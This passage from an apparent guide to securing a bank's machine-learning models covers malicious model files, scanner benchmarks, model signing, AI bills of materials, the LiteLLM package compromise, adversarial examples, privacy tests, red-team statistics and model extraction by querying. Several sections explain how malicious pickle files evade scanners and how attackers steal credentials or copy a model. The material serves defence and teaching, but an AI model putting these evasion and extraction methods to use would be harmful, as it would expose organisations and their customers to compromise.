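Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, measured how common custom code is. They collected repositories from five model-sharing platforms and kept those that carried a "custom code" tag or contained files with the names that loading libraries look for. They then traced which Python files could run while a model loads and found 67,009 out of 128,487.

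Three static analysers, or code scanners, checked these files. Bandit looks for common Python mistakes, Semgrep matches patterns of risky code, and CodeQL follows how data moves through a program. The last three columns of the table give the share of custom-code repositories in which each analyser found at least one weakness.

| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
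|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% | None |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% | None |

The custom-code column adds up to 46,097, but the figure in the paper's text is around 45,000. Some of these models may load without their custom code, because the count includes any model that has a file with the right name. The high percentages for OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub come from a few dozen repositories.

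Most of the weaknesses are minor. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which are checks that Python can be told to skip, and over 98% of CodeQL's findings concerned comparisons of secret values whose timing might reveal the secret. Semgrep's results are more relevant to model loading because about two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face involved unsafe loading of data, often through pickle.

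These findings don't show how many of the repositories are malicious. The analysers mainly find careless programming, so an attacker who writes tidy code to download a second file may not trigger any of them. The researchers also ran YARA, which searches for known traces of malware, and it found matches in 6.98% of the Hugging Face repositories. But 83% of those matches were for a 3D file format, and the researchers saw no clear evidence of malware.

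The platforms differ more in their defences. Siddiq and colleagues compared them as of October 2025.

| Platform | Who can publish | Documented malware scanning | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone; badges confirm an organisation's identity, not its models' safety | Several scanners on every upload | On the website, including for individual files |
| OpenCSG | Anyone, with some moderation | None | None documented |
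| ModelScope | Anyone | None | Only after download |
| OpenMMLab | Contributors whose work the maintainers have reviewed | None | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | Anyone | None | A prompt before the code runs |

No platform fully isolates custom code from the rest of the user's machine. The bank has to do that itself, for example by loading new models on a machine with no credentials and no network connection.

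Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 developer discussions, most of them on GitHub, about the settings that permit custom code. Many developers just wanted a model to load and complained about version conflicts or cloud services that forbid remote code. Some refused to enable the setting and edited the model's files by hand instead. Others believed the setting only let the library read a model's description, or confused it with pinning, which means requesting one fixed version of a repository.

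That last confusion matters because the two settings complement each other. Pinning the version of a model's code that the bank has reviewed prevents the publisher from changing what the bank runs later. If the bank enables the other setting without pinning, every new download may bring code that nobody at the bank has seen.

### How well scanners work

A model scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and checks the functions they import against a list. ModelScan uses a denylist of dangerous functions, so it misses any that its makers did not think of. Fickling uses an allowlist of safe functions and flags everything else, including harmless models built with an unusual library. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, combines the two approaches.

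Three recent tests of these tools produced very different results. Kellas and colleagues used mostly real models from Hugging Face, and Qin and colleagues extended that collection. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) built artificial files and grouped near-identical ones together. The last two columns exclude files for which the scanner returned no verdict.

| Test | Scanner | Gave a verdict | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
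|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues: 84 malicious, 252 harmless | ModelScan | 100% | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| Qin and colleagues: 92 malicious, 959 harmless | ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| | PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| | Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| Lan and colleagues: 70 malicious groups, 65 harmless | ModelScan | 49.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | ModelAudit | 100% | 0% | 92.3% |
| | Fickling | 81.5% | 0% | 100% |

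In the test by Lan and colleagues, every verdict ModelScan gave was correct, but it gave none for 48 of the 70 malicious groups. A company that treated files without a verdict as safe would have let in more than two-thirds of the attacks. Rejecting those files would have stopped all the attacks but also blocked 20 harmless groups.

The false alarms in that test occurred partly because many of the harmless files were deliberately written with constructions that a cautious scanner will flag. But Fickling did just as badly on the real models in Qin and colleagues' test. If the bank scanned 200 harmless pickle models a year, then at the rates in their test ModelScan would raise about ten false alarms, PickleScan 57 and Fickling 199. Staff who investigate 57 false alarms a year may stop reading them carefully, and this is more likely with 199.

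ModelScan missed nine malicious models in Kellas and colleagues' test. Five used functions that were not on its denylist, three fetched the harmful part only during loading, and one placed it after a marker at which ModelScan stopped reading. Qin and colleagues found that a pickle file can also refer to a function by a code number and change what that number stands for, so the dangerous function is never named where a scanner looks for it. Attackers can also pack a pickle file inside an archive in a way that PyTorch can open but the scanners cannot. All three scanners failed on seven such files.

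DITTO, Qin and colleagues' own scanner, works through a file's instructions without executing the risky ones, then uses a language model to assess whether the suspicious steps belong to normal loading. It therefore doesn't rely only on a list of names. It detected all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, taking about four seconds per file. However, its developers assembled the benchmark themselves, and the results depend heavily on the language model. DITTO missed 24 attacks with GPT-4.1-nano but made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

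Other formats can also contain code, and scanners built for pickle are little help with them. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), PickleScan classified all the test attacks as "not a pickle". JFrog's scanner flagged harmless Keras models as unsafe because they contained a type of layer that can hold custom code. Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns, so one scanner can catch an attack that another misses, but using several scanners also produces more false alarms.

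### Restricted loading and formats that hold only numbers

Loading software can refuse to import anything outside a short list of functions, without judging the file in advance. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6, with a "weights-only" loader. In Kellas and colleagues' test, that loader stopped all 84 malicious models but also refused 95 of the 252 harmless ones. Their own tool, PickleBall, builds a separate list for each library by analysing its code. It also stopped all the malicious models, and it refused 51 harmless ones.

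Among 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had at least one model that PyTorch's weights-only loader would reject. The developers of flair, a text analysis library, turned off weights-only loading so that their models would load. A data scientist who uses flair may therefore wrongly believe that PyTorch's default still applies.

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, avoids the problem. A safetensors file has a header that gives the name, size and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The file contains no instructions for the loader to carry out. Kellas and colleagues report that independent security audits have examined the format and that experts consider it secure.

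The bank should use safetensors wherever it can, but the format protects only the weights. A repository can combine safetensors weights with custom Python code, and publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file beside the new one. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of well-known language models that came with an extra pickle file of training settings. If only a pickle version exists, the bank can convert it, but this requires loading the file once, so the bank should do it on an isolated machine. Safetensors also suits neural networks better than some other models. If the bank's fraud model were a collection of decision trees, for example, it would not fit neatly into blocks of numbers.

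A backdoor learned from poisoned data is part of the model's weights, so it survives in any file format. The gift-card attack in the previous section would produce a valid safetensors file with no hidden code for a scan to find.

### Signing a model, step by step

A digital signature lets the bank check who approved a model and whether anyone has changed it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenSSF's signing format works. The bank would use it as follows.

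1. The training job computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights and the configuration.
2. It writes the name and hash of each file in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can create it.
4. It saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself stays as it was. It may also record the signing in a log.
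5. Before loading the model, the scoring service checks that the signature is valid and that it belongs to the training job, the only signer the bank accepts for this model.
6. The service computes the hashes again from the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differs, it refuses to load the model.

One signature covers the whole folder because a model's files depend on each other. If the bank signed them separately, an intruder could combine today's weights with last month's configuration, and every signature would still be valid. Hashing a large model takes a long time, so the software can hash several files, or parts of one file, at once.

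*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing models as early as possible and verifying them as late as possible. If the bank signs a model only when it enters the registry, an insider could alter it after training and still get it signed. If the bank verifies the model only after download, someone could replace the file before the service loads it.

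### Sigstore and build records

The private key is a weak point, because a thief who copies it can sign anything in the bank's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need to store a key for long. A person logs in with an existing account, or a program presents its workload identity, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key and expires within minutes. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log, which shows that it was made while the certificate was valid. The bank can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it did not make.

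A public log lets anyone see when the bank releases models and which identities sign them, so OMS also supports private Sigstore installations and ordinary company keys. Sigstore does not help if an attacker takes over the account or the training job, because the attacker can then get a genuine certificate.

A signature shows who signed a model but not how it was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for recording how software was built, and Google (2023) proposed applying it to models. For the bank's nightly model, such a record would add the name of the training job and the hashes of the training table and the finished model to the lineage record from the previous section. OpenSSF recommends these records for tracing where and how a suspicious model was built. They are trustworthy only if the training system writes them automatically, since a data scientist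 who fills them in by hand can make mistakes or lie.

CoSAI describes three kinds of claim that a producer can sign: that a model has a certain hash, that it came from a certain process and inputs (a build record), or that it has some other property, such as a test score. Each claim is only as trustworthy as the person or system that makes it, but a customer who discovers a false one knows whose claims to distrust in future.

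### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since they were signed, and that the signer controlled a particular key or account at the time. CoSAI says that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It also does not rule out hidden code, so a pickle file containing malware can have a valid signature.

The fake OpenAI repository shows why the signer's name matters. Its owner could have signed the files as "Open-OSS", and software that checked only for a valid signature would have accepted them. The bank has to specify in advance that a model from OpenAI needs OpenAI's signature.

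Signatures also don't show whether a model is current. Suppose the bank fixes the false gift-card labels and releases a clean model. The poisoned model from night 20 still has a valid signature from the bank's training job, so if an intruder puts it back, it will pass the check. The release job therefore has to keep a signed record of which version should be live, and the scoring service has to consult it.

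All of this assumes that the cryptography behind the signature is secure. If someone learned to forge signatures made with the algorithm the bank used, the bank would have to re-sign its models with a different one.

### Who signs models

In April 2025, Google, the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer announced the first stable version of OpenSSF's signing software (Google, 2025). NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, so the signatures do not cover the period between training and release that CoSAI is concerned about.

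Other publishers are at an earlier stage. IBM signs its Granite language models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental, and Red Hat publishes instructions for verifying Granite models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, automatically signs each model at upload with the uploader's identity. This spares authors any extra work, but users have to trust Kaggle to sign the right files.

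These examples show that signing works on a large scale, but not how many users verify the signatures. A signature that nobody checks offers no protection, and most of the published instructions require users to install a tool and run a command by hand to check one.

### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM, is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. If researchers discover a backdoor in a public language model, a bank can search its AI-BOMs to find every system that uses the model, instead of asking each team. Some laws also require companies to keep such lists.

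The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as ways to list ordinary software. This is a shortened CycloneDX entry for the bank's downloaded language model, with invented details:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "merchant-name-encoder",
  "version": "2.1",
  "publisher": "Example Lab",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..." }],
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
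  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "text embedding",
      "datasets": [{ "ref": "merchant-names-2025" }]
    }
  }
}
```

The hash ties the entry to one exact file, and the dataset reference points to another entry in the same list. The `modelCard` section holds the information publishers usually put in a model card, a page that describes a model's purpose, training and limits. SPDX records similar information but gives the model and the dataset separate entries and links them with a relationship such as "trained on".

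CycloneDX can describe both models and datasets. It added a model type and a model card in version 1.5, in 2023, and also has a type for data. OpenSSF's August 2025 whitepaper states that CycloneDX "does not yet cover key components" of machine-learning pipelines, while SPDX's latest version can record AI-related information. For models and datasets, the claim about CycloneDX was already out of date, but OpenSSF may have meant the steps of the pipeline, such as a nightly training job. CycloneDX can describe those too, though in a general section on how components were made rather than one designed for machine learning.

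The content of an AI-BOM is a bigger problem than the format. Much of the content comes from model cards, which are often missing or incomplete. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than a fifth of the cards covered risks and limitations. The usual templates also have no section on security. An AI-BOM converted from such a card has the same gaps.

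### Refusing a model at deployment

Signatures and AI-BOMs are most useful when software checks them automatically. Kubernetes can run a check before it starts a container and block the container if the check fails.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on for this. It runs a small verification program before the main one, and if the model's signature is wrong, the main program doesn't start. The add-on is at an early "alpha" stage and checks only workloads with a particular label. If a developer forgets the label or an intruder removes it, the model goes into service unverified. The bank would need a second rule that rejects any unlabelled workload that uses a model.

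Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, goes further and checks the licence as well. A licence sets the terms on which others may use a model, and the example site accepts only two permissive ones, Apache 2.0 and MIT. The cluster has no connection to the internet. It accepts models only from an internal registry, and each needs a signature from the site's operator and a signed AI-BOM. Mikhalev tests the rules every day with models that should fail, including these:

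| Test model | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, with a signed AI-BOM and an allowed licence | Admitted | Meets every rule |
| Unsigned | Refused | No signature from the operator |
| Signed by a stranger | Refused | No signature from the operator |
| Signed, but without an AI-BOM | Refused | No signed AI-BOM |
| Signed, with an AI-BOM that declares only GPL version 3 | Refused | Licence not on the list |

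The last model would have passed a signature-only check. The operator's key was genuine, but nobody had compared the model's licence with the site's policy.

The daily tests are worth copying because a broken check can look like a working one as long as every model is good. The licence rule still has a gap, at least in the shortened form that Mikhalev prints. It requires the AI-BOM to contain at least one model with an allowed licence, so a list of two models could pass even if only one had such a licence. This would matter to the bank, whose fraud system includes both its own model and the downloaded one. The bank's rule should require an allowed licence for every outside model on the list.

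Kubernetes also checks only the models named in a workload's configuration, so it misses any model that a program downloads after starting. Mikhalev's cluster prevents such downloads from outside because it has no internet connection. The bank can get much the same protection by letting the scoring service connect only to the registry.

For the fraud model, the bank could combine all this into one check that runs every morning before the release. The new model has to:

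- carry a signature from the nightly training job, with matching hashes for every file;
- be the version that the release job approved, so that an old model cannot return unnoticed;
- contain no pickle files or custom code, apart from exceptions that the security team has reviewed and pinned;
- come with a signed AI-BOM in which every outside model has an allowed licence.

If a new model fails the check, the bank keeps using yesterday's, which does little harm for a day or two. The check may also break, for instance because a certificate has expired, and after a week without new models the card-fraud team will want to switch it off. The bank should decide beforehand who may switch off the check and for how long, and have the system record each time they do.

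## Security checks before a model is released

A fraud-detection model can carry a valid signature, contain no hidden code, and still approve every fraudulent purchase made at a certain time of day. A bank therefore has to test how the model behaves before releasing it, as well as check the code and packages that produced it. Teams combine these tests in a release gate, an automated sequence of checks that blocks the release if any of them fails.

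Suppose one of the bank's data scientists notices that many frauds come from phones the customer has never used, and builds a version of the fraud model that takes this into account. The work starts in a notebook and ends with a request to replace the current training code. On the way, the candidate model goes through these checks.

| Check | Origin | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Secret scanning | DevSecOps, extended to notebooks | Passwords and access keys |
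| Dependency checks | DevSecOps, unchanged | Packages with known flaws or unexpected versions |
| Code and configuration analysis | DevSecOps, unchanged | Dangerous commands, excessive rights |
| Model file checks | New | Hidden code, missing signatures |
| Accuracy tests | New | Missed frauds and refused customers, by merchant category |
| Robustness tests | New | Frauds that get through after small changes |
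| Privacy tests | New | Signs of whose payments were in the training data |
| Policy rules | DevSecOps method, new rules | Any result outside the bank's limits |
| Human approval | DevSecOps, with new questions | Risks that the bank has no automatic test for |

The tools that OpenSSF lists for each stage also include both general software security tools and tools made for machine learning. Dependency-Check and Grype, which look up known flaws in packages, work for any software. NB Defense scans notebooks, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox attacks models.

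### Notebooks, packages and configuration

A secret scanner searches for text that looks like a password or key. Amazon's long-lived access keys, for example, start with the same four letters. Notebooks need special treatment because they save results. If the data scientist once printed a database connection's settings, the password may still be in the saved output after the line that printed it is deleted. The output may also include a table of real customers' payments. When the scanner finds a key, the bank has to revoke it, because deleting it from the notebook leaves it in older copies. A second scan on the data scientist's own computer can catch the key before it leaves that computer.

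The dependency check covers every package the candidate uses, including indirect dependencies. Static analysis then checks the new code and might flag a data-cleaning script that loads a pickle file. A configuration scanner might flag a request to give the new training job access to all of the bank's storage.

None of these tools would detect a mistake in the experiment. If the new feature records whether a phone is on the bank's list of stolen phones, and the data scientist uses today's list for last year's payments, the model learns from information the bank didn't have at the time. It will score very well in testing and much worse in use. OpenSSF advises teams to keep training and test data in their natural time order. The gate can enforce part of this by rejecting any test set that contains payments older than the newest training payment, but a person still has to check when the bank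 knew each feature's value.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The bank might use LiteLLM, a Python package that routes requests to language models, in the program that drafts letters about disputes. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site where most Python users get their packages.

The attackers probably got in through a security tool. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that the project ran in its build system and that attackers had already compromised. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), this compromise exposed a long-lived token for publishing packages. The attackers could then upload directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build system and its checks.

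The first malicious version, 1.82.7, ran the attackers' code when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. The security company Snyk explains in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* that version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even in programs that don't use LiteLLM. The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens, keys for logging in to other machines, and environment variables, where many programs keep secrets. It encrypted this data and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

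LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the site and breaks the time down. The first report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to act on it.

In that time, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally gets around 1,700 downloads a minute, so nearly half of all installations were fetching whatever version was newest. The number of victims is unknown, since one build system may download the same package many times a day.

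| Check | Would it have kept the malicious versions out? |
|---|---|
| Lookup of known flaws | No, because nobody had reported these versions yet |
| The installer's standard hash check | No, because the attackers published with valid credentials and the hashes matched |
| Lock file | Yes, unless someone updated it during the attack |
| Three-day cooldown | Yes |

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package, and the installer rejects anything else. This protected users of LiteLLM's official container image, whose makers had fixed the package versions in advance. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, which many Python users rely on for this purpose, records versions but no hashes.

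A cooldown makes the installer ignore packages newer than, say, three days. This delays urgent security fixes, so some update tools exempt them. Cooldowns depend on someone else finding the malware during the wait. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from worried users, and if every user waited three days, researchers who scan new packages would have to find more of the malware themselves.

Similar attacks have followed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) records that PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, was compromised in April. In November, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework within about half an hour, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

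The route through Trivy also affects how the bank should build its gate. In *Proactive Defense* (2026), Google Cloud's incident responders describe attackers who target security scanners and AI developer tools because these have elevated rights in build systems. The bank should pin its scanner versions, as it does for other packages, and run the scanners in a job that cannot publish anything or read production secrets.

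### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it. The small fraud model from the first section gives a night-time payment to an unfamiliar foreign merchant a score of 0.79. If the thief waits until morning, z falls by 2.0 to −0.7 and the score falls to 0.33, so the bank approves the payment.

Changes to an image can be too small for a person to notice and still alter a model's score, because thousands of tiny changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get z = 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. An attacker who knows the weights raises or lowers each pixel by 0.03, whichever reduces z. Together, these changes reduce z by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3, so z becomes −1.5 and the score falls to 0.18.

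The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does the same for more complicated models:

altered input = input + ε × sign(gradient of the loss).

The loss measures how wrong the model is, and its gradient shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to make the model more wrong. The attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, which usually makes the attack stronger. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, then makes that change slightly larger.

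In adversarial training, the training program attacks the current version of the model, gives the altered inputs their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. It repeats this throughout training. In mathematical terms, it looks for the weights θ that give

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where x is an input, y its correct label, δ a change within the permitted size, and L the loss. The inner part finds the worst change to each input, and the outer part finds the weights that cope best with those changes. The model becomes more resistant to changes of that size and kind, but not necessarily to others.

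### Tests on pedestrians and handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues tested a set of defences on a system that finds pedestrians in street photographs, using 2,975 images for training and 500 for testing. They attacked the training data by changing 10% of the labels from pedestrians to objects such as trees and streetlights, and attacked the trained model with FGSM and DeepFool. The defended version combined adversarial training, mixing patches from different images, stopping training early, and transferring what the model had learned to a second model.

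The table gives the miss rate (the share of pedestrians the system failed to find), averaged over several levels of false alarms. It covers pedestrians who were fairly large in the picture and mostly visible.

| Attack | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| False labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
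| False labels and FGSM | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 percentage points but prevented a much larger drop under attack. Much of the benefit may have come from adversarial training with early stopping, which sometimes worked as well as the full set of defences or better.

The defended system took 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39, and its monitoring needed another 2.3 GB of memory. In a separate run, doubling the size of the changes used in adversarial training, to prepare the model for stronger attacks, raised its miss rate at convergence from 16.35% to 23.65%. The model also needed 450 passes through the data instead of 320. An undefended model needed 290 passes and missed 11.3%.

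In *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps*, Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues (2026) automated adversarial training with Kubeflow, an open-source platform for running machine-learning pipelines on Kubernetes. Their system compares a model's accuracy on new data with its accuracy at release. If accuracy drops by more than 5%, the system starts adversarial training.

The test used images of handwritten digits. The attacker was an insider who copied the model and used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to create altered images. The table shows the results when adversarial training used image changes of the same size as those in the attack.

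| Size of change (ε) | Accuracy under attack, original model | Retrained model, attacker has the original | Retrained model, attacker has the retrained one | Retrained model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 64.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.20 | 48.4% | 92.9% | 88.6% | 99.0% |
| 0.25 | 33.4% | 89.4% | 83.3% | 98.8% |

The retrained model did worse when the attacker had a copy of it, so release checks should always use attacks made for the candidate model, not altered images made for an older one. The evaluation was also mild, because Bouras and colleagues attacked only with single-step FGSM, which is weaker than the PGD method they used in training.

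The paper does not report the running time, but it can be estimated from the training settings. The original training made 10 passes through the data. Adversarial training made 20, with 20 attack steps per weight update. If an attack step takes about as long as a normal training step, the retraining took roughly 40 times as much computing as the original training. That is manageable for handwritten digits but could be a serious burden for a large model.

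The trigger could also be delayed at the bank, because measuring accuracy on new payments requires correct labels, and the disputes that supply them can take weeks to arrive. The bank would do better to run the attack and the retraining before release.

It would also need a different attack, because a fraudster cannot change every field by a tiny amount but can choose another time, shop or price. Suppose the new-phone model catches 800 of 1,000 known frauds. A test program creates 20 realistic variations of each fraud, and the model catches every variation of only 560, or 70% of the 800. The data scientist adds altered frauds to the training data and retrains the model. The new candidate catches 780 of the original frauds and every variation of 660, or about 85% of the 780. The team now has to check how many more honest customers the new candidate refuses, since similar training in the Italian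 bank study increased false alarms.

### Privacy tests and conflicts between defences

The privacy test simulates a membership inference attack. The bank takes 1,000 payments from the training data and 1,000 that the model has never seen, and a program uses the model's scores to guess which are which. Random guessing gets about 1,000 of the 2,000 right. A result of 1,020 means that the model leaks very little on average, while 1,400 suggests that it has memorised many of its training examples. A few customers with unusual payments may be much easier to recognise than the average suggests, so the bank should test those separately.

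If the candidate fails, the data scientist can use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one record can influence the model. But this may undo some of the work on robustness. Sharma and colleagues, whose Landseer project tests defences in combination, found that differential privacy and adversarial training interfere with each other. They cite earlier research in which models trained with both did poorly on new data.

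They ran more than 700 combinations on a standard collection of small photographs and counted a change of more than 2% in any measure as a real effect. Some of the results were:

| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, then a tool that removes backdoors after training | They conflict |
| Adversarial training on data from which a tool has removed outliers | Both protections improve |
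| Adversarial training, plus a second robustness defence after training | More robust than with either alone |
| Robustness defence after training, plus privacy noise in the live service | Robustness falls, privacy does not improve |
| Watermark, plus adversarial training | They conflict |

A watermark is a hidden pattern of behaviour that lets an owner prove that someone has stolen the model. Many watermarks work like a harmless backdoor, in which secret inputs produce an agreed answer. This probably explains why they also conflict with tools that remove backdoors. The order of the steps can matter too. When the pipeline included adversarial training, the watermark survived better if the tool removed outliers before the owner added the watermark.

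Defences applied before or during training affected other defences in more than 95% of combinations, while those applied after training were easier to combine. Predicting conflicts without experiments is unreliable. One earlier method predicted that adversarial training and backdoor removal would work together, but its developers' own tests showed that they did not.

Because the experiments used one dataset, one small neural network and mostly the settings from the original papers, the bank can't assume that the same pairs will conflict in a fraud model. After adding any defence, it should rerun every test on the finished model, including those it passed before. Many published defences will not be ready to test. Of the 35 that Sharma and colleagues considered, 11 had no public code and another six had faults that stopped them from running.

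### Policy rules and human approval

The tests produce numbers, and someone has to decide which numbers are good enough. With policy as code, the team writes these limits in a file that the release system reads. The bank's file might look like this, with invented limits:

```yaml
model: card-fraud
require:
  secrets_found: 0
  package_versions: locked_with_hashes
  minimum_package_age_days: 3
  largest_drop_in_fraud_caught: 10_points_in_any_category
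  altered_frauds_caught: at_least_80_percent_of_unaltered
  membership_guesses_correct: at_most_55_percent
  approvals: [card_fraud_owner, security_engineer]
if_result_missing: refuse
if_refused: keep_current_model
```

The first new-phone model fails the robustness rule with 70%, and the second passes with 85%. The line about missing results is needed because a test that crashes reports no problems, and a badly written gate would count that as a pass. The bank also has to protect the file, since anyone who can change the limit from 80 to 50 can get a model through without improving it. The data scientist who submits a model should therefore not be able to approve a change to its limits.

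Zhang and colleagues propose a similar rule for their pedestrian detection system, which must keep at least 80% of its normal performance under FGSM and DeepFool attacks. They don't define performance, but if it means 100% minus the miss rate, the undefended model fails because it keeps 71% under FGSM and 68% under DeepFool. The defended model passes, with 96% and 92%. They warn that their settings suit pedestrian detection and could do harm in other applications, so the bank has to choose its own.

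Their policy also requires a data scientist and a security engineer to approve every version of a model, including retrained ones. A model that changes every night would need 730 approvals a year, and the approvers would soon stop reading what they approve. The bank could ask people to approve new features, new data sources and changes to the limits, and release the nightly model automatically if it meets the existing rules.

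The approvers of the new-phone model have some questions they can't settle by testing. Customers who have just replaced a broken phone will look more suspicious, so the head of card fraud has to decide whether catching more thieves is worth the complaints.

An approval is also only as secure as the account that gives it. After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release system with isolated environments and stricter checks. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers published malicious packages again in October, using stolen GitHub login tokens both to submit and to approve them. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the malicious version again ran through Python's startup mechanism and stole credentials. The bank should prevent anyone from approving their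 own change and require a fresh login with a physical security key for each approval, so that a token copied from a laptop is not enough to approve a change.

### Red teaming and the limits of a passed test

Automated tests repeat known attacks, so red teaming adds people who look for new ones. The bank could give a small team test cards, a copy of the scoring service and a goal, such as getting $5,000 of gift cards past the model in a week. The team might vary the payments, file false disputes, or discover that the service approves everything when it is overloaded. The team records the steps of each successful attack so that others can repeat it. The developers then fix the weakness and add the attack to the gate. OpenSSF similarly recommends security tests built around the threats to a particular system.

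If the team finds nothing, the result is weaker than it looks. Suppose it makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance p of success, the probability of 300 failures would be (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

At 95% confidence, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. If it were higher, a test of this size would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

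A 1% attack success rate is not low for a model that strangers can try repeatedly. A fraudster who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose the 300 attempts were 30 versions of each of ten ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together. The team has then in effect made only ten attempts, and the same formula gives an upper limit of 26% for the success rate.

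Real attackers also break the assumption by learning from each refusal. Suppose the model approves gift cards below a certain price and refuses those above it. If the limit is between $1 and $1,000, a thief can find it to the nearest dollar in about ten attempts by trying $500, then $250 or $750 depending on the answer, and continuing to halve the range. A test that tries random payments measures how often a careless thief would succeed, so it is a poor guide to the risk from one who adapts. The red team should therefore see the model's answers and have time to adapt, and its report should state how many different approaches it tried and how much it knew about the model.

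A red team's result applies only to the model it attacked. A bank that replaces its fraud model every night therefore needs to replay the recorded attacks on each new version. If the new version passes, the old attacks no longer work, but that may be because the developers trained the model on them. To find out whether the model can resist other attacks, the bank has to keep some attacks out of the training data and ask the red team for new ones.

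## Protecting and monitoring the model in service

Once the bank's fraud model is live, outsiders can attack it without breaking in, because the service has to answer their requests. Cardholders influence its input with every purchase. Suppose the bank also sells fraud scores to small online shops, which send a payment's details and get back a probability. The program that drafts letters about disputes passes customers' own words to a vendor's language model.

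### Copying a model by querying it

A dishonest shop could use its access to copy the fraud model. The small model from the first section calculates z = −4 + 1.5a + 2.0n + 1.8m and turns z into a score p. The shop doesn't know the numbers −4, 1.5, 2.0 and 1.8, but it can recover z from any score as ln(p / (1 − p)), so four payments are enough to work them out.

| Payment sent | Score returned | z | What the shop learns |
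|---|---|---|---|
| No risky features | 0.018 | −4.0 | The constant is −4 |
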